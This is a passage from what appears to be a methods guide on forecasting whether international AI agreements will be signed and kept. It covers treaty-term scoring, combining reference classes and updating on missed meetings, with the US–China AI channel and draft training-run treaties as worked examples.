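After the adjustment for verification, the training treaty had a 73% chance of going five years without a breach, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Multiplying by 0.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 gives odds of 2.1 to 1, or 68%. The commercial factor, 0.5, matters most. Without it the result would be 81%, and with a factor of 0.25 it would be 51%.

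The chance of signature falls further. The invented 30% used earlier for a proposed treaty corresponds to odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of about 17%.

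## Scoring an accord by its terms

The adjustments for weak verification and commercial stakes would apply to almost any treaty limiting AI training, but two drafts could still differ in their penalties, their exit clauses and how easily the parties could update them. A forecaster who has the text can score these terms, but the score should move the forecast only a little, because there is little evidence about most of them and because states choose a treaty's terms to suit the problem they face.

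### Why strong terms can go with failure

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security that governments had registered with the United Nations. The sample gives a two-page pact on locusts the same weight as a famous treaty. Her *(Re)discovering the continent* reports how common various terms are in these agreements.

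| Term | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Dispute settlement | About half of agreements, but under a third of environmental ones |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Formal punishment | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements, far fewer on security and the environment |
| Fixed duration | Over 80% of economic agreements, just over half of environmental ones |
| A new intergovernmental body | Absent from the average agreement |

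These figures describe binding agreements that entered into force. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper on an earlier version of the sample, explains that the sample leaves out informal agreements and those whose duties nobody could observe even in principle. Neither the US–China channel nor a summit declaration would have qualified.

One group of researchers recorded the terms of each agreement, and a different group judged what problem the states were trying to solve. For a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the strait between them, for example, the second group noted that discharges were hard to see and that treating less wastewater would save towns and industries money. Koremenos found that dispute settlement clauses were more common when states had something to gain by cheating or were uncertain about the future. States seem to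 add such clauses where they expect trouble, so agreements with these clauses could fail more often even if the clauses help.

Suppose states have made 100 agreements on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, and have put enforcement clauses mostly in the hard ones (the figures are invented).

| Problem | With an enforcement clause | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) |
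| Hard | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) |
| All | 58 of 100 succeed (58%) | 78 of 100 succeed (78%) |

The clause raises the success rate by 20 points on hard problems and doesn't lower it on easy ones. But a forecaster who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the clause lowers the success rate by 20 points.

Koremenos goes further and argues that states strongly tempted to cheat will not comply unless the agreement has suitable provisions for disputes or punishment. Chayes and Chayes would disagree. The sample records what agreements contain, not whether the parties complied, so it can't settle the matter.

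### Enforcement clauses

Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that looked likely to make treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no association with effectiveness.

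The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so they did not single it out after seeing the results. But states chose which treaties got enforcement clauses, so other differences between the treaties could explain the result.

The size of the effect is also hard to use in a forecast. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each study's result to a Z-statistic, which is normally an estimate divided by its standard error. A large Z-statistic can come from a large study as well as from a large effect, and it cannot be converted into percentage points of compliance.

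A treaty can also be enforced in ways its text does not mention. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave punishment out by design, and contrasts the NPT, which has no punishment provisions, with the International Coffee Agreements, which describe them in great detail. The UN Security Council still imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006. A forecaster should therefore score the text, then separately consider what a violator would lose in practice.

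### Exit, duration and updating

An easy exit can help an accord get signed and then weaken it. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares exit clauses to insurance. More states will join, and accept deeper commitments, if they know they can leave. Once the treaty is in force, though, a state that expects its partners to leave has less reason to invest in complying.

Helfer cites a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 randomly chosen treaties. Exit clauses appeared in 60% of them, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. The most common clauses require six or twelve months' notice. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

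Strict exit clauses, like enforcement clauses, may signal a difficult partner. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) coded 2,536 bilateral investment treaties and calculated how long each would bind a state that gave notice the day after ratifying. When the capital-exporting country was a democracy, this period tended to be longer the less democratic its partner was. Huikuri and Shim think democracies try to lock in the governments they trust least.

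States unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, and India, Ecuador and Indonesia made 121 of those exits. One government's change of policy can evidently matter more than the wording of its treaties. Exit clauses mainly change when an exit takes effect, as with the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which lasted only 107 days. Huikuri and Shim do not claim that easy exit clauses make exits more likely.

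The evidence on updating comes mostly from individual cases. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten limits without ratifying a new treaty, while Russia's veto has kept items off the Wassenaar lists. Koremenos found some kind of flexibility in 96% of agreements, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from knowing that an accord is flexible. The feature that matters for AI is whether someone can change a technical limit quickly.

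### Precision, disputes and standing bodies

Koremenos's examples of precision range from a tax treaty between Italy and Australia, which defines each tax and the criteria for residence, to the Genocide Convention, which leaves open whether states must intervene militarily to prevent genocide. Precision makes a rule easier to follow but also makes a breach easier to prove, and none of these studies estimates how much it improves compliance.

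Little direct evidence supports dispute settlement, since Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from complaint mechanisms. Koremenos cautions against judging a procedure by how often states use it, because a rarely used one may still discourage breaches.

Standing bodies also tend to appear where trust is low. International organisations help monitor 63% of disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight, but international organisations tend to last, so a standing body is better evidence that an accord will survive than that it will work.

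### Number of parties and ratification

Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have smaller effects. They suggest that negotiators weaken the text to satisfy more governments, but they call the pattern only suggestive. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Trade and finance treaties work best anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of the forum from that of the subject.

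Approval by a legislature seems to be a good sign that an agreement will last, since US treaties outlast executive agreements, but a much weaker sign that it will have an effect. Studies that measured a treaty's impact from its signature found the largest effects, and Hoffman writes that those looking at ratification found much smaller ones and those looking at entry into force found none.

### A scoring sheet

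The sheet below applies to an accord that governments have already agreed to, or to a draft, assuming they will agree to it. More points mean stronger terms for compliance or survival.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | No penalty for a breach | Penalties exist, but a key party could block them | A body can penalise any party without its consent |
| Precision and deadlines | General aims only | At least one duty that outsiders can check, or a date | Most main duties have numbers, dates or clear tests |
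| Exit and duration | Parties can leave at once, or the accord expires within the forecast period | Parties must give less than a year's notice | Parties must give a year's notice or stay for a minimum term |
| Disputes | No procedure | Parties consult, or a key party can block a ruling | A court or body can rule without the accused party's consent |
| Standing body | None | Recurring meetings or a contact point | Permanent staff |
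| Number of negotiating parties | More than 50 | 6 to 50 | 2 to 5 |
| Ratification | Not binding | Binding, with no requirement for legislatures to approve it | Binding, and legislatures normally have to approve it |
| Updating | No written process | Only by an amendment that every party accepts | A body can change technical limits without an amendment |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and some items have better evidence behind them than others. Enforcement is the best-supported predictor of whether an accord has an effect, and ratification of whether it survives. A forecaster could reasonably drop the item on disputes.

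### Four accords scored

| Item | Bletchley Declaration | US–China dialogue and channel | Council of Europe convention | 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision and deadlines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exit and duration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Disputes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Standing body | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of negotiating parties | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
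| Ratification | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Updating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

The Bletchley Declaration gets one point for promising another meeting in 2024, and one because 28 countries and the EU are a medium-sized group.

The US–China arrangement gets one point for its November date, although the governments have not published a definition of an incident. It gets a second for the channel, which is a contact point of sorts, though a strict scorer might withhold the second point until the governments say who will staff the channel. The zero for updating is a little unfair, because officials can change an informal arrangement whenever both sides agree.

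The Council of Europe convention mostly states general principles, but each party must report on its implementation within two years of joining. Parties can leave on three months' notice. They are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the convention provides no penalties. The parties meet as a conference, assisted by the Council of Europe's permanent staff. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. The convention gets no points for size, because the negotiators represented the Council's 46 members, 11 other countries and the EU.

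The draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to prevent companies and governments from building AI far more capable than humans until someone can show how to do it safely. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for smaller runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

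The draft gets only one point for enforcement, even though it allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. Its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection on its territory. The draft also lets any party take "protective actions" against a violator on its own, but rivals can already threaten each other without a treaty.

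*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority vote. It would get two points for enforcement and two for disputes. But the United States and China might be less willing to sign it, since neither could veto inspections.

The draft gets full marks for updating because the head of its technical body could change the computing limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. It loses a point on ratification because it would be binding but does not require legislatures to approve it.

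### Moving a base rate by a few points

A score of 13 out of 16 is not an 81% probability. The draft scores highest of the four but is the least likely to take effect. Its terms are elaborate because it requires so much. Its limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was already public when the draft appeared. The Bletchley Declaration scores lowest, yet the governments did meet again in 2024.

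A score is more useful for comparing an accord with others in its reference class. New START, for example, gets 11 points. It gets none for enforcement, one each for exit (three months' notice), disputes and its standing commission, and two for each of the other four items. If the training treaty copied the terms of the 2025 draft, it would score two points more than New START.

Before making that comparison, the forecaster should drop any item that the base rate already reflects. The compliance rate for nuclear treaties comes from agreements that legislatures had approved, so ratification should not count again. Without that item, the draft has 12 points and New START has 9.

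A cautious rule is to multiply the odds by 1.1 for each point of difference, counting no more than four points in either direction. The 1.1 is a guess, chosen to keep the effect small. The training treaty had a 68% chance of going five years without a breach, or odds of 2.1 to 1. Three extra points give 2.1 × 1.1^3 = 2.8, or about 74%. At the four-point limits, the forecast would be roughly 60% or 75%.

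Even raising the forecast to 74% may be too much. New START capped arsenals at levels both sides could accept, while the draft would stop work that both governments value, so the draft's stronger terms may only compensate for a harder problem. Leaving the forecast at 68% would also be reasonable.

### Testing the sheet

A forecaster could test the sheet on agreements whose outcomes are known, such as those in the Uppsala database. One person would score the texts as signed, preferably without knowing what happened next, and another would record whether each agreement lasted and whether the parties complied. They should compare agreements that addressed similarly difficult problems, to avoid the mistake in the invented example. They could use half of the cases to replace the guess of 1.1 with an estimate, and the other half to check whether the estimate improves the forecasts.

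A weak correlation between score and outcome would be hard to detect. With 30 agreements, the correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The forecaster would need nearly 200 agreements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, and the database has only 128.

The method of combining items into a score also affects the result. Koremenos wanted to know whether more complete agreements were less likely to include clauses sending disputes to a court or arbitrator. An index that added up five signs of completeness, such as length and precision, had a correlation of −0.03 with such clauses, or practically none. When Koremenos combined the same signs using factor analysis, which weights items by how they vary together, the correlation was −0.45. Individual items could therefore be predictive even when their total is not.

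The test also requires at least two people to score each text independently. Koremenos's coders trained for nine months and then disagreed, on average, on about 4% of the questions about each agreement. Scoring an agreement's precision required so much judgement that a third person checked those scores across the whole sample. Untrained scorers using a one-page sheet will probably disagree more often.

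Some of their agreement will be due to chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two people gave the same score on 24 of the 32 items in the table of four accords, they would agree 75% of the time. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, kappa is (0.75 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 0.58. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. They should then look at the items on which they disagreed, rewrite the criteria and try again on different accords. If they still disagree about an item, they should drop it.

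## Combining several reference classes into one forecast

In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecast how long the United States and China would take to negotiate an agreement regulating large AI training runs. He averaged the negotiating times of five reference classes.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
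| First agreements to cover each main category of nuclear weapon | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted mean of the five classes is 4.5 years. The safeguards agreements, which let international inspectors check that NPT members are not diverting nuclear material, contribute 1.9 of those years despite having only a fifth of the weight. Guest timed them from the day a country joined the NPT until its safeguards agreement took effect, but timed the other four classes only until signature. Those four contribute 2.66 years with a total weight of 0.8, so their weighted mean without the safeguards class is about 3.3 years.

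Guest then lowered the 4.5-year figure to four years, with a 90% range of two to eight. He counted from the point when policymakers and the public became so worried about extreme AI risks that drastic measures were possible. He thought frightened leaders would probably hurry, though they might also delay while they learned more about the problem. Dropping a single reference class would have lowered the figure by more than a year, compared with half a year for this adjustment.

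Guest also wanted to know how often proposed agreements are made, but he found no good reference class for that. Kreps's list of 48 proposed arms control agreements, 29 of which entered into force, comes close, but it probably omits proposals that were abandoned early. Guest instead used his judgement to estimate a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow, or about 40% for both. Those figures assume that leaders and the public are already alarmed and that campaigners are pushing hard for an agreement.

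### Three ways to combine rates

The simplest method is a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Each p is the rate in one class, each w is that class's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose three classes have survival rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, and the forecaster gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The weighted average is 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.09, or 57%.

The second method averages the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds:

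L = w₁ ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃ ÷ (1 − p₃))

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

The three log-odds are 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85. Their weighted average is 0.39, which converts back to about 60%.

The two methods differ more when one rate is extreme. If the 90% became 99%, the simple average would rise only to 59%, but the log-odds average would rise to 70%. A rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the forecaster would have to apply Laplace's rule first.

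If the forecaster thinks the accord will behave like one of the classes but is unsure which, a simple average is correct, with each class weighted by the chance that the accord will behave like it. Averaging log-odds makes more sense for combining several people's estimates of the same probability, especially if each person has seen different evidence. Forecasters choosing reference classes for an accord are usually unsure which class applies, so the simple average is a sensible default.

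Neither method deals with the fact that some classes are tiny. Partial pooling does, by drawing the rate in a small class towards the overall rate:

adjusted rate = (k + m × r) ÷ (n + m)

The class has k successes in n cases, r is the overall rate, and the forecaster gives r as much weight as m cases. Laplace's rule is the special case where r = 50% and m = 2.

Of the eight sets of official US–China talks counted earlier, three were still meeting after about three years, so the overall rate r is 37.5%. The three that began before 2010 all lasted, and the five that began later all failed. With m = 4, the adjusted rate is (3 + 1.5) ÷ 7, or 64%, for the older talks and (0 + 1.5) ÷ 9, or 17%, for the newer ones. Both are more believable than the raw rates of 100% and 0%. A statistician with dozens of classes could estimate m from how much their rates vary, but a forecaster with only two or three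 has to guess it.

Partial pooling can mislead when two classes have good reason to differ. Governments kept all six of their dated promises about AI meetings, documents and new bodies, if late or partial delivery counts, but neither of their two promises to prepare limits. Pulling the second rate towards the first would ignore the reasons limits are harder to agree on.

### Setting the weights

Before weighting the rates, the forecaster should convert them to the same outcome and period. About 89% of typical US executive agreements last at least five years, and about 40% of US–China talks are still meeting after three years. Averaging those figures gives 65%, which isn't a meaningful probability because they measure different outcomes over different periods.

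The weights should depend on how closely each class resembles the accord in its parties, its form and how much it requires. Guest gave the most weight to security agreements proposed by great powers, which is reasonable for a US–China agreement. It is best to write down the weights before looking up the rates, because someone who already knows that the rates are 90%, 60% and 30% can get any answer between 30% and 90% by choosing suitable weights.

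A forecaster who has already used partial pooling does not need to give small classes a lower weight, because doing so would penalise them twice for their size.

Classes can also overlap. Guest's last class is a subset of the one above it, so its agreements count in both. If they made up a quarter of the broader class (an invented share), their total weight would be 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 35%. The forecaster can fix this by removing them from the broader class, whose mean would then fall from 2.9 years to 2.8. The correction is small here because the two means are close. A more serious problem, which Guest acknowledged, is that treating overlapping classes as independent makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

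### Counting each feature once

A forecaster who has chosen a reference class because of some feature should not adjust for that feature again. Suppose parties comply with 60% of unverified agreements and 80% of verified ones (both figures are invented). The forecaster wants a compliance rate for an unverified accord whose monitors have a 60% chance of catching a breach, compared with 90% under the verified agreements. The rule used earlier multiplies the odds of compliance by 60 ÷ 90, or two-thirds. Applying it to the 60% compliance rate for unverified agreements would give 50%, but that rate already reflects the lack of verification.

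The adjustment should apply only to the verified class, where it lowers the rate from 80% to 73%. With equal weights, the combined rate is (73 + 60) ÷ 2, or about 67%. Averaging the two classes first and then adjusting the result would have given 61%. Adjusting each class separately before combining them is therefore safer.

The same mistake can happen with a single event. The 2024 AI talks in Geneva are already one of the five failures among the eight sets of US–China talks, so a forecaster who uses that record and then subtracts another ten points because "the last AI dialogue went nowhere" has counted Geneva twice.

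### The US–China channel at the end of 2028

The question is whether the AI incident channel will be in use on 31 December 2028. It resolves as yes if neither government has a public decision in effect to end or suspend it and at least one has confirmed that a message or test was sent over it during 2028. A yes is easier to reach here than in the earlier question about September 2029, which also required the dialogue to survive.

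The channel first has to open in time. The base rate for keeping dated AI promises of this kind is 88%, but nobody set a date for the channel, so 85% seems fair.

The second step is for the two governments to keep using it. If it opened in late March 2027, as it would if it took as long as the Board of Trade did, it would have to last 21 months. Two classes show whether people went on using an arrangement:

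- US–China official talks. Three of the eight were clearly still going after 21 months. The cybercrime dialogue and the crisis communications group faded more slowly than the other failures, so the number could be as high as five. Laplace's rule gives between 40% and 60%, and the middle is 50%.
- Communication links between nuclear-armed rivals. Washington and Moscow have the 1963 hotline and the missile launch notifications. Washington and Beijing have had a presidential link, a defence link and a cybercrime hotline. The first four seem to have stayed in use for at least 21 months. The dialogue behind the cybercrime hotline lapsed, so it is safer to count that hotline as a failure. Four out of five gives 5 ÷ 7, or 71%, under Laplace's rule.

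The channel looks more like the links, but that list is short and probably leaves out obscure failures. The talks also include the attempts closest in subject, so they get a weight of 0.6 and the links get 0.4. The combined rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 71%, or about 59%. Averaging the log-odds also gives 59%. The 2015 cyber pledge accounts for a failure in both lists, and removing its hotline from the links would raise the combined rate to 63%.

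This average should exclude the survival rate for executive agreements, because that rate counts dormant agreements as surviving. It should also exclude the 22% estimate of how often China answers promptly in a crisis, because a routine test is enough for the forecast question to resolve yes.

The last step is public confirmation, and its 75% probability is a guess. The White House would probably like to announce a successful test, but militaries often keep such tests quiet.

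| Step | Chance | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The channel opens in time | 85% | Counted (six AI promises), then lowered by judgement |
| The two sides are still using it in 2028 | 59% | Counted rates, judged weights |
| A government confirms a message or test | 75% | Judged |
| All three | 38% | 0.85 × 0.59 × 0.75 |

The forecast probability doesn't need to be lowered further for the risk of a suspension, because the record of US–China talks already includes suspended dialogues as failures.

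The end date matters a great deal because a new American president takes office on 20 January 2029, three weeks after the question closes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes how the Geneva channel did not survive the last change of administration. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the talks planned for September 2026 the first on AI under Donald Trump, 28 months after Geneva. A forecast for the end of 2029 should therefore be well below 38%.

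The presidential transition helped end the Geneva talks, but they had already stalled several months before Trump returned to office, so they would probably have counted as a failure anyway. There is therefore probably little reason to raise the 2028 forecast just because this question avoids a transition.

Asia Society blames the failure of the Geneva dialogue on its staffing, saying the American side relied on generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council, who lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander regard the same delegation as technical experts and blame the mismatch with China's political officials. Both explanations could be partly right, but a forecaster can't tell from one failed dialogue which staffing would have saved it.

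More broadly, Asia Society argues that neither government has an agency with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, Scott Bessent leads the talks with a small Treasury staff, while most of the government's testing expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power over the release of models. Asia Society concludes that leaders' support without such agencies produces "a channel, not a process". This suggests that the dialogue will be fragile, but it gives less reason to doubt that two officials can exchange a test message once a year. Earlier US–China talks may also have had similar weaknesses, which makes it hard to know how much to adjust. The forecast therefore stays at 38%.

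The new arrangement did start quickly. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on a dialogue in May, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that officials had discussed AI by 21 September. The gap was about four months, compared with six for the first attempt. The faster start deserves little weight, because the first attempt also reached its first session without much trouble and then stopped.

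### The summit declaration and the training treaty

Suppose a summit declaration promises a report by the next summit, and the question is whether the report will appear, even if late or incomplete. The two relevant classes are AI promises about meetings, documents and new bodies, which have a lenient rate of 88%, and summit promises in general, which the G20 Research Group scores at about 70%. Both figures come from counts, though the second is an average compliance score rather than a share of promises kept. If we judge that the first class deserves a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25, the combined estimate is about 84%.

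If the declaration also promised agreed limits on AI by a certain date, the forecast for that clause would start at 25%. If the two promises were independent, the chance of keeping both would be 0.84 × 0.25, or 21%. Even if they were not, the chance could not be above 25%, so nearly all the doubt about such a declaration comes from the clause on limits.

The treaty limiting training runs has more stages. Suppose the question is whether the United States and China sign it by the end of 2033, bring it into force, and then keep it for five years without a serious breach or collapse.

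| Stage | Chance | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm about AI makes drastic measures possible by the end of 2028 | 50% | Judged |
| Serious US–China negotiations follow | 40% | Judged by Guest |
| The two countries sign within five years of becoming alarmed | 70% | Counted negotiating times, adjusted by Guest |
| The treaty enters into force | 75% | Counted: six of eight treaties between Washington and Moscow |
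| No serious breach in five years | 68% | Counted rate, then adjusted by judgement |
| The treaty survives those five years if nobody breaches it | 95% | Counted (six treaties), then raised by judgement |
| All six | 7% | Product |

Guest's forecast for the negotiating time was roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. With a median of four years and a 90% range of two to eight, it gives about a 70% chance of agreement within five years. Guest assumed that serious talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, so the 70% is probably too high for talks that could break down.

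The first three stages give a 14% chance of signature. The earlier estimate was 17%, which came from an invented starting figure and reductions for dual use and commercial stakes. The closeness of the two estimates doesn't strongly confirm either, because both depend mostly on judgement. The reductions shouldn't also apply to the 14%, since Guest had already considered the burden on the two countries, distrust of China and the difficulty of agreeing on verification.

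The survival figure is 95% rather than the usual 90% because a breach is one of the main reasons treaties collapse, and the previous row already excludes cases with a breach. If the two countries sign, the chance of passing the remaining stages is 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.95, or 48%.

### How much the answers could change

A forecaster can check which inputs matter by changing them one at a time. The low figure for the channel's continued use comes from replacing the 50% rate for talks with 17%, the estimated rate for talks that began after 2010. The high figure comes from leaving out the talks and using only the links.

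| Input for the channel | Plausible range | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The channel opens in time | 70–95% | 31–42% |
| The two sides are still using it in 2028 | 39–71% | 25–45% |
| A government confirms a message or test | 50–90% | 25–45% |

The forecast would be 14% with all three inputs at their lowest and 61% with all three at their highest. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so 25% to 50% seems a fair range. The choice between the two averaging methods changes the result by less than a percentage point, so the forecaster's time is better spent finding obscure hotlines or deciding whether the question requires public confirmation. Without that requirement, the forecast would be 50%.

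The forecast for the report promised in a declaration is 70% or 88%, depending on which of the two classes is used alone. The range for the training treaty is much wider in relative terms. If the chance of signature could be from 5% to 30%, the forecast runs from about 2% to 15%, even with the later stages fixed. Better data on past treaties would not narrow that range much, because the uncertainty is mostly about whether the two governments will want a treaty.

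### When a meeting is missed

A missed meeting is evidence against an accord only to the extent that failing accords miss more meetings than lasting ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a miss if the answer will be yes ÷ chance of a miss if it will be no)

The earlier calculation for the dialogue used miss rates of 10% and 50%, and a missed November session lowered the forecast from 40% to 12%. The forecast for the channel should move less, because officials could test the channel without holding a formal session. Suppose the November session takes place in 80% of the cases in which the channel is in use at the end of 2028, and in 60% of the others. A missed session then multiplies the odds that the channel is in use by 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, and a confirmed session multiplies them by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33.

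| What happens | Multiply the odds by | Forecast for the channel, starting at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments confirm a November session | 1.33 | 45% |
| The session takes place up to three months late | 0.8 | 33% |
| Three months pass with no session and no new date | 0.5 | 23% |
| The next scheduled session is missed as well | 0.67 more | 17% |

All these multipliers are subjective estimates. The second miss counts for less than the first because the same quarrel could easily cause both. Likewise, if a dispute over Taiwan led to a cancelled session, the forecaster should lower the odds only once for both events.

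Governments sometimes confirm weeks later that a meeting took place, so without any news of the November session, the forecaster could wait until the end of February 2027 before treating it as missed. An announced postponement with a new date should change the forecast less than silence of the same length.

A public suspension in 2027 would lower the forecast only partway, because the four suspensions of military contacts since 1998 lasted about nine months on average. A suspension that began in October 2028 would lower it almost to zero. News about the channel should replace the relevant estimate in the calculation. For instance, if the two governments confirmed that the channel had opened, the 85% estimate would become 100% and the forecast would rise to 44%.

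Slow progress on the training treaty would be weaker evidence than a missed session of the dialogue, because such treaties usually take years. Under Guest's distribution, about 25% of successful negotiations finish within three years and 70% within five. If three years had passed without a signature, the chance of signing by the fifth would be (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 60%, only ten percentage points lower than at the start.

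## Checking the result against published forecasts

Combining the reference classes gave the training treaty about a 14% chance of being signed by the end of 2033, and a 7% chance of also entering into force and then lasting five years without a serious breach. Forecasting websites, prediction markets and expert surveys have covered similar agreements, and a large disagreement with their forecasts could point to a mistake. These forecasts are mainly useful for checking the chance of signature, because hardly anyone has published a forecast of whether governments will keep an AI accord.

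### Signing a treaty and joining one

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into a single probability. In late 2024, its question *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2030, based on only 19 forecasters. Another Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, described the treaty in the same words but required both countries to be party to it, which normally means that they have ratified it and it has entered into force. The forecast for that question was 20%.

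| Deadline | Both sign | Both are party | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| 2035 | 58% | 30% | 52% |
| 2040 | 70% | 37% | 53% |

Countries that are party to a treaty have usually signed it, so the last column is roughly the chance that a signed treaty binds both countries by the deadline. Delay could explain some of the shortfall. If ratification took two years, only treaties signed before 2028 would count by 2030, and at a steady rate the chance of signature before 2028 would be about 23%, close to the forecast of 20%. But delay can't explain the figures for 2040, because the same method gives a 66% chance of signature before 2038, far above the forecast of 37%. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that more than 40% of signed treaties would never bind both countries.

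That is more pessimistic than the record between Washington and Moscow, where six of eight signed treaties entered into force. The forecasters may have been thinking of the US Senate, or two small groups may have answered the two questions without comparing them. Using 55% instead of 75% for entry into force would lower the training treaty's overall chance from 7% to 5%, so the forecast doesn't depend much on which rate is right.

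Both figures later fell. In 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed a 26% chance of signature before 2030 (26 forecasters) and a 16% chance that both countries would be parties by then (22 forecasters).

In June 2026, Metaculus listed a 9% chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029, based on a larger group of 144 forecasters. Such an agreement would be closer to the training treaty. Much of the difference from 26% comes from the shorter period. At a constant rate, 26% over four and a half years is about 15% over two and a half. The wording probably explains some of the rest, since a treaty that only monitored AI development would satisfy the older question but not the newer one.

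### Professional forecasters and foreign policy experts

In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began working with Metaculus's professional forecasters on confidence-building measures between the United States and China, which are steps such as hotlines that reduce the risk of accidental war. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, said the aim was to estimate how likely such measures were to succeed, but their first forecasts covered the dangers. The median forecaster gave a 19% chance of an air or naval incident between the two countries' forces before 2028. The forecasters also gave a 20% chance that the United States would build a neural network into its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that this would be public knowledge by 2038. One of them split that into a 60% chance that it would happen and a 35%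 chance that the public would find out, or 21% for both. The forecast for the US–China incident channel needed a separate step for public confirmation because a channel could also exist without the public finding out.

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and experts. One of its scenarios included a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 operations. In it, China resisted at first, then complied because its access to AI chips depended on taking part. The scenario described how a treaty could come about, and the workshop did not claim it was likely. It also put China at least five years behind, which now looks wrong given DeepSeek's competitive models. On average, five or six people answered each question, and the organisers described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

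The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed far more people. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents placed international AI governance in 2035 on a scale from fully fragmented to fully coherent, with all major countries following common, enforced rules. Brandt and Segal report the answers as scores out of 100, with higher scores meaning more coherence. More than 80% of the scores were below 50, and the median was 29. Because the scores measure coherence, the median can't be read as a 29% chance of a treaty.

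CFR's survey *AI and the Next Global Order* asked about something like the training treaty. It asked respondents how likely it was that a binding multilateral treaty on frontier AI, with verification beyond voluntary reporting, would be in force by 2035. They chose from five answers ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely". These answers can't be converted into a probability, because "likely" might mean 60% to one person and 85% to another.

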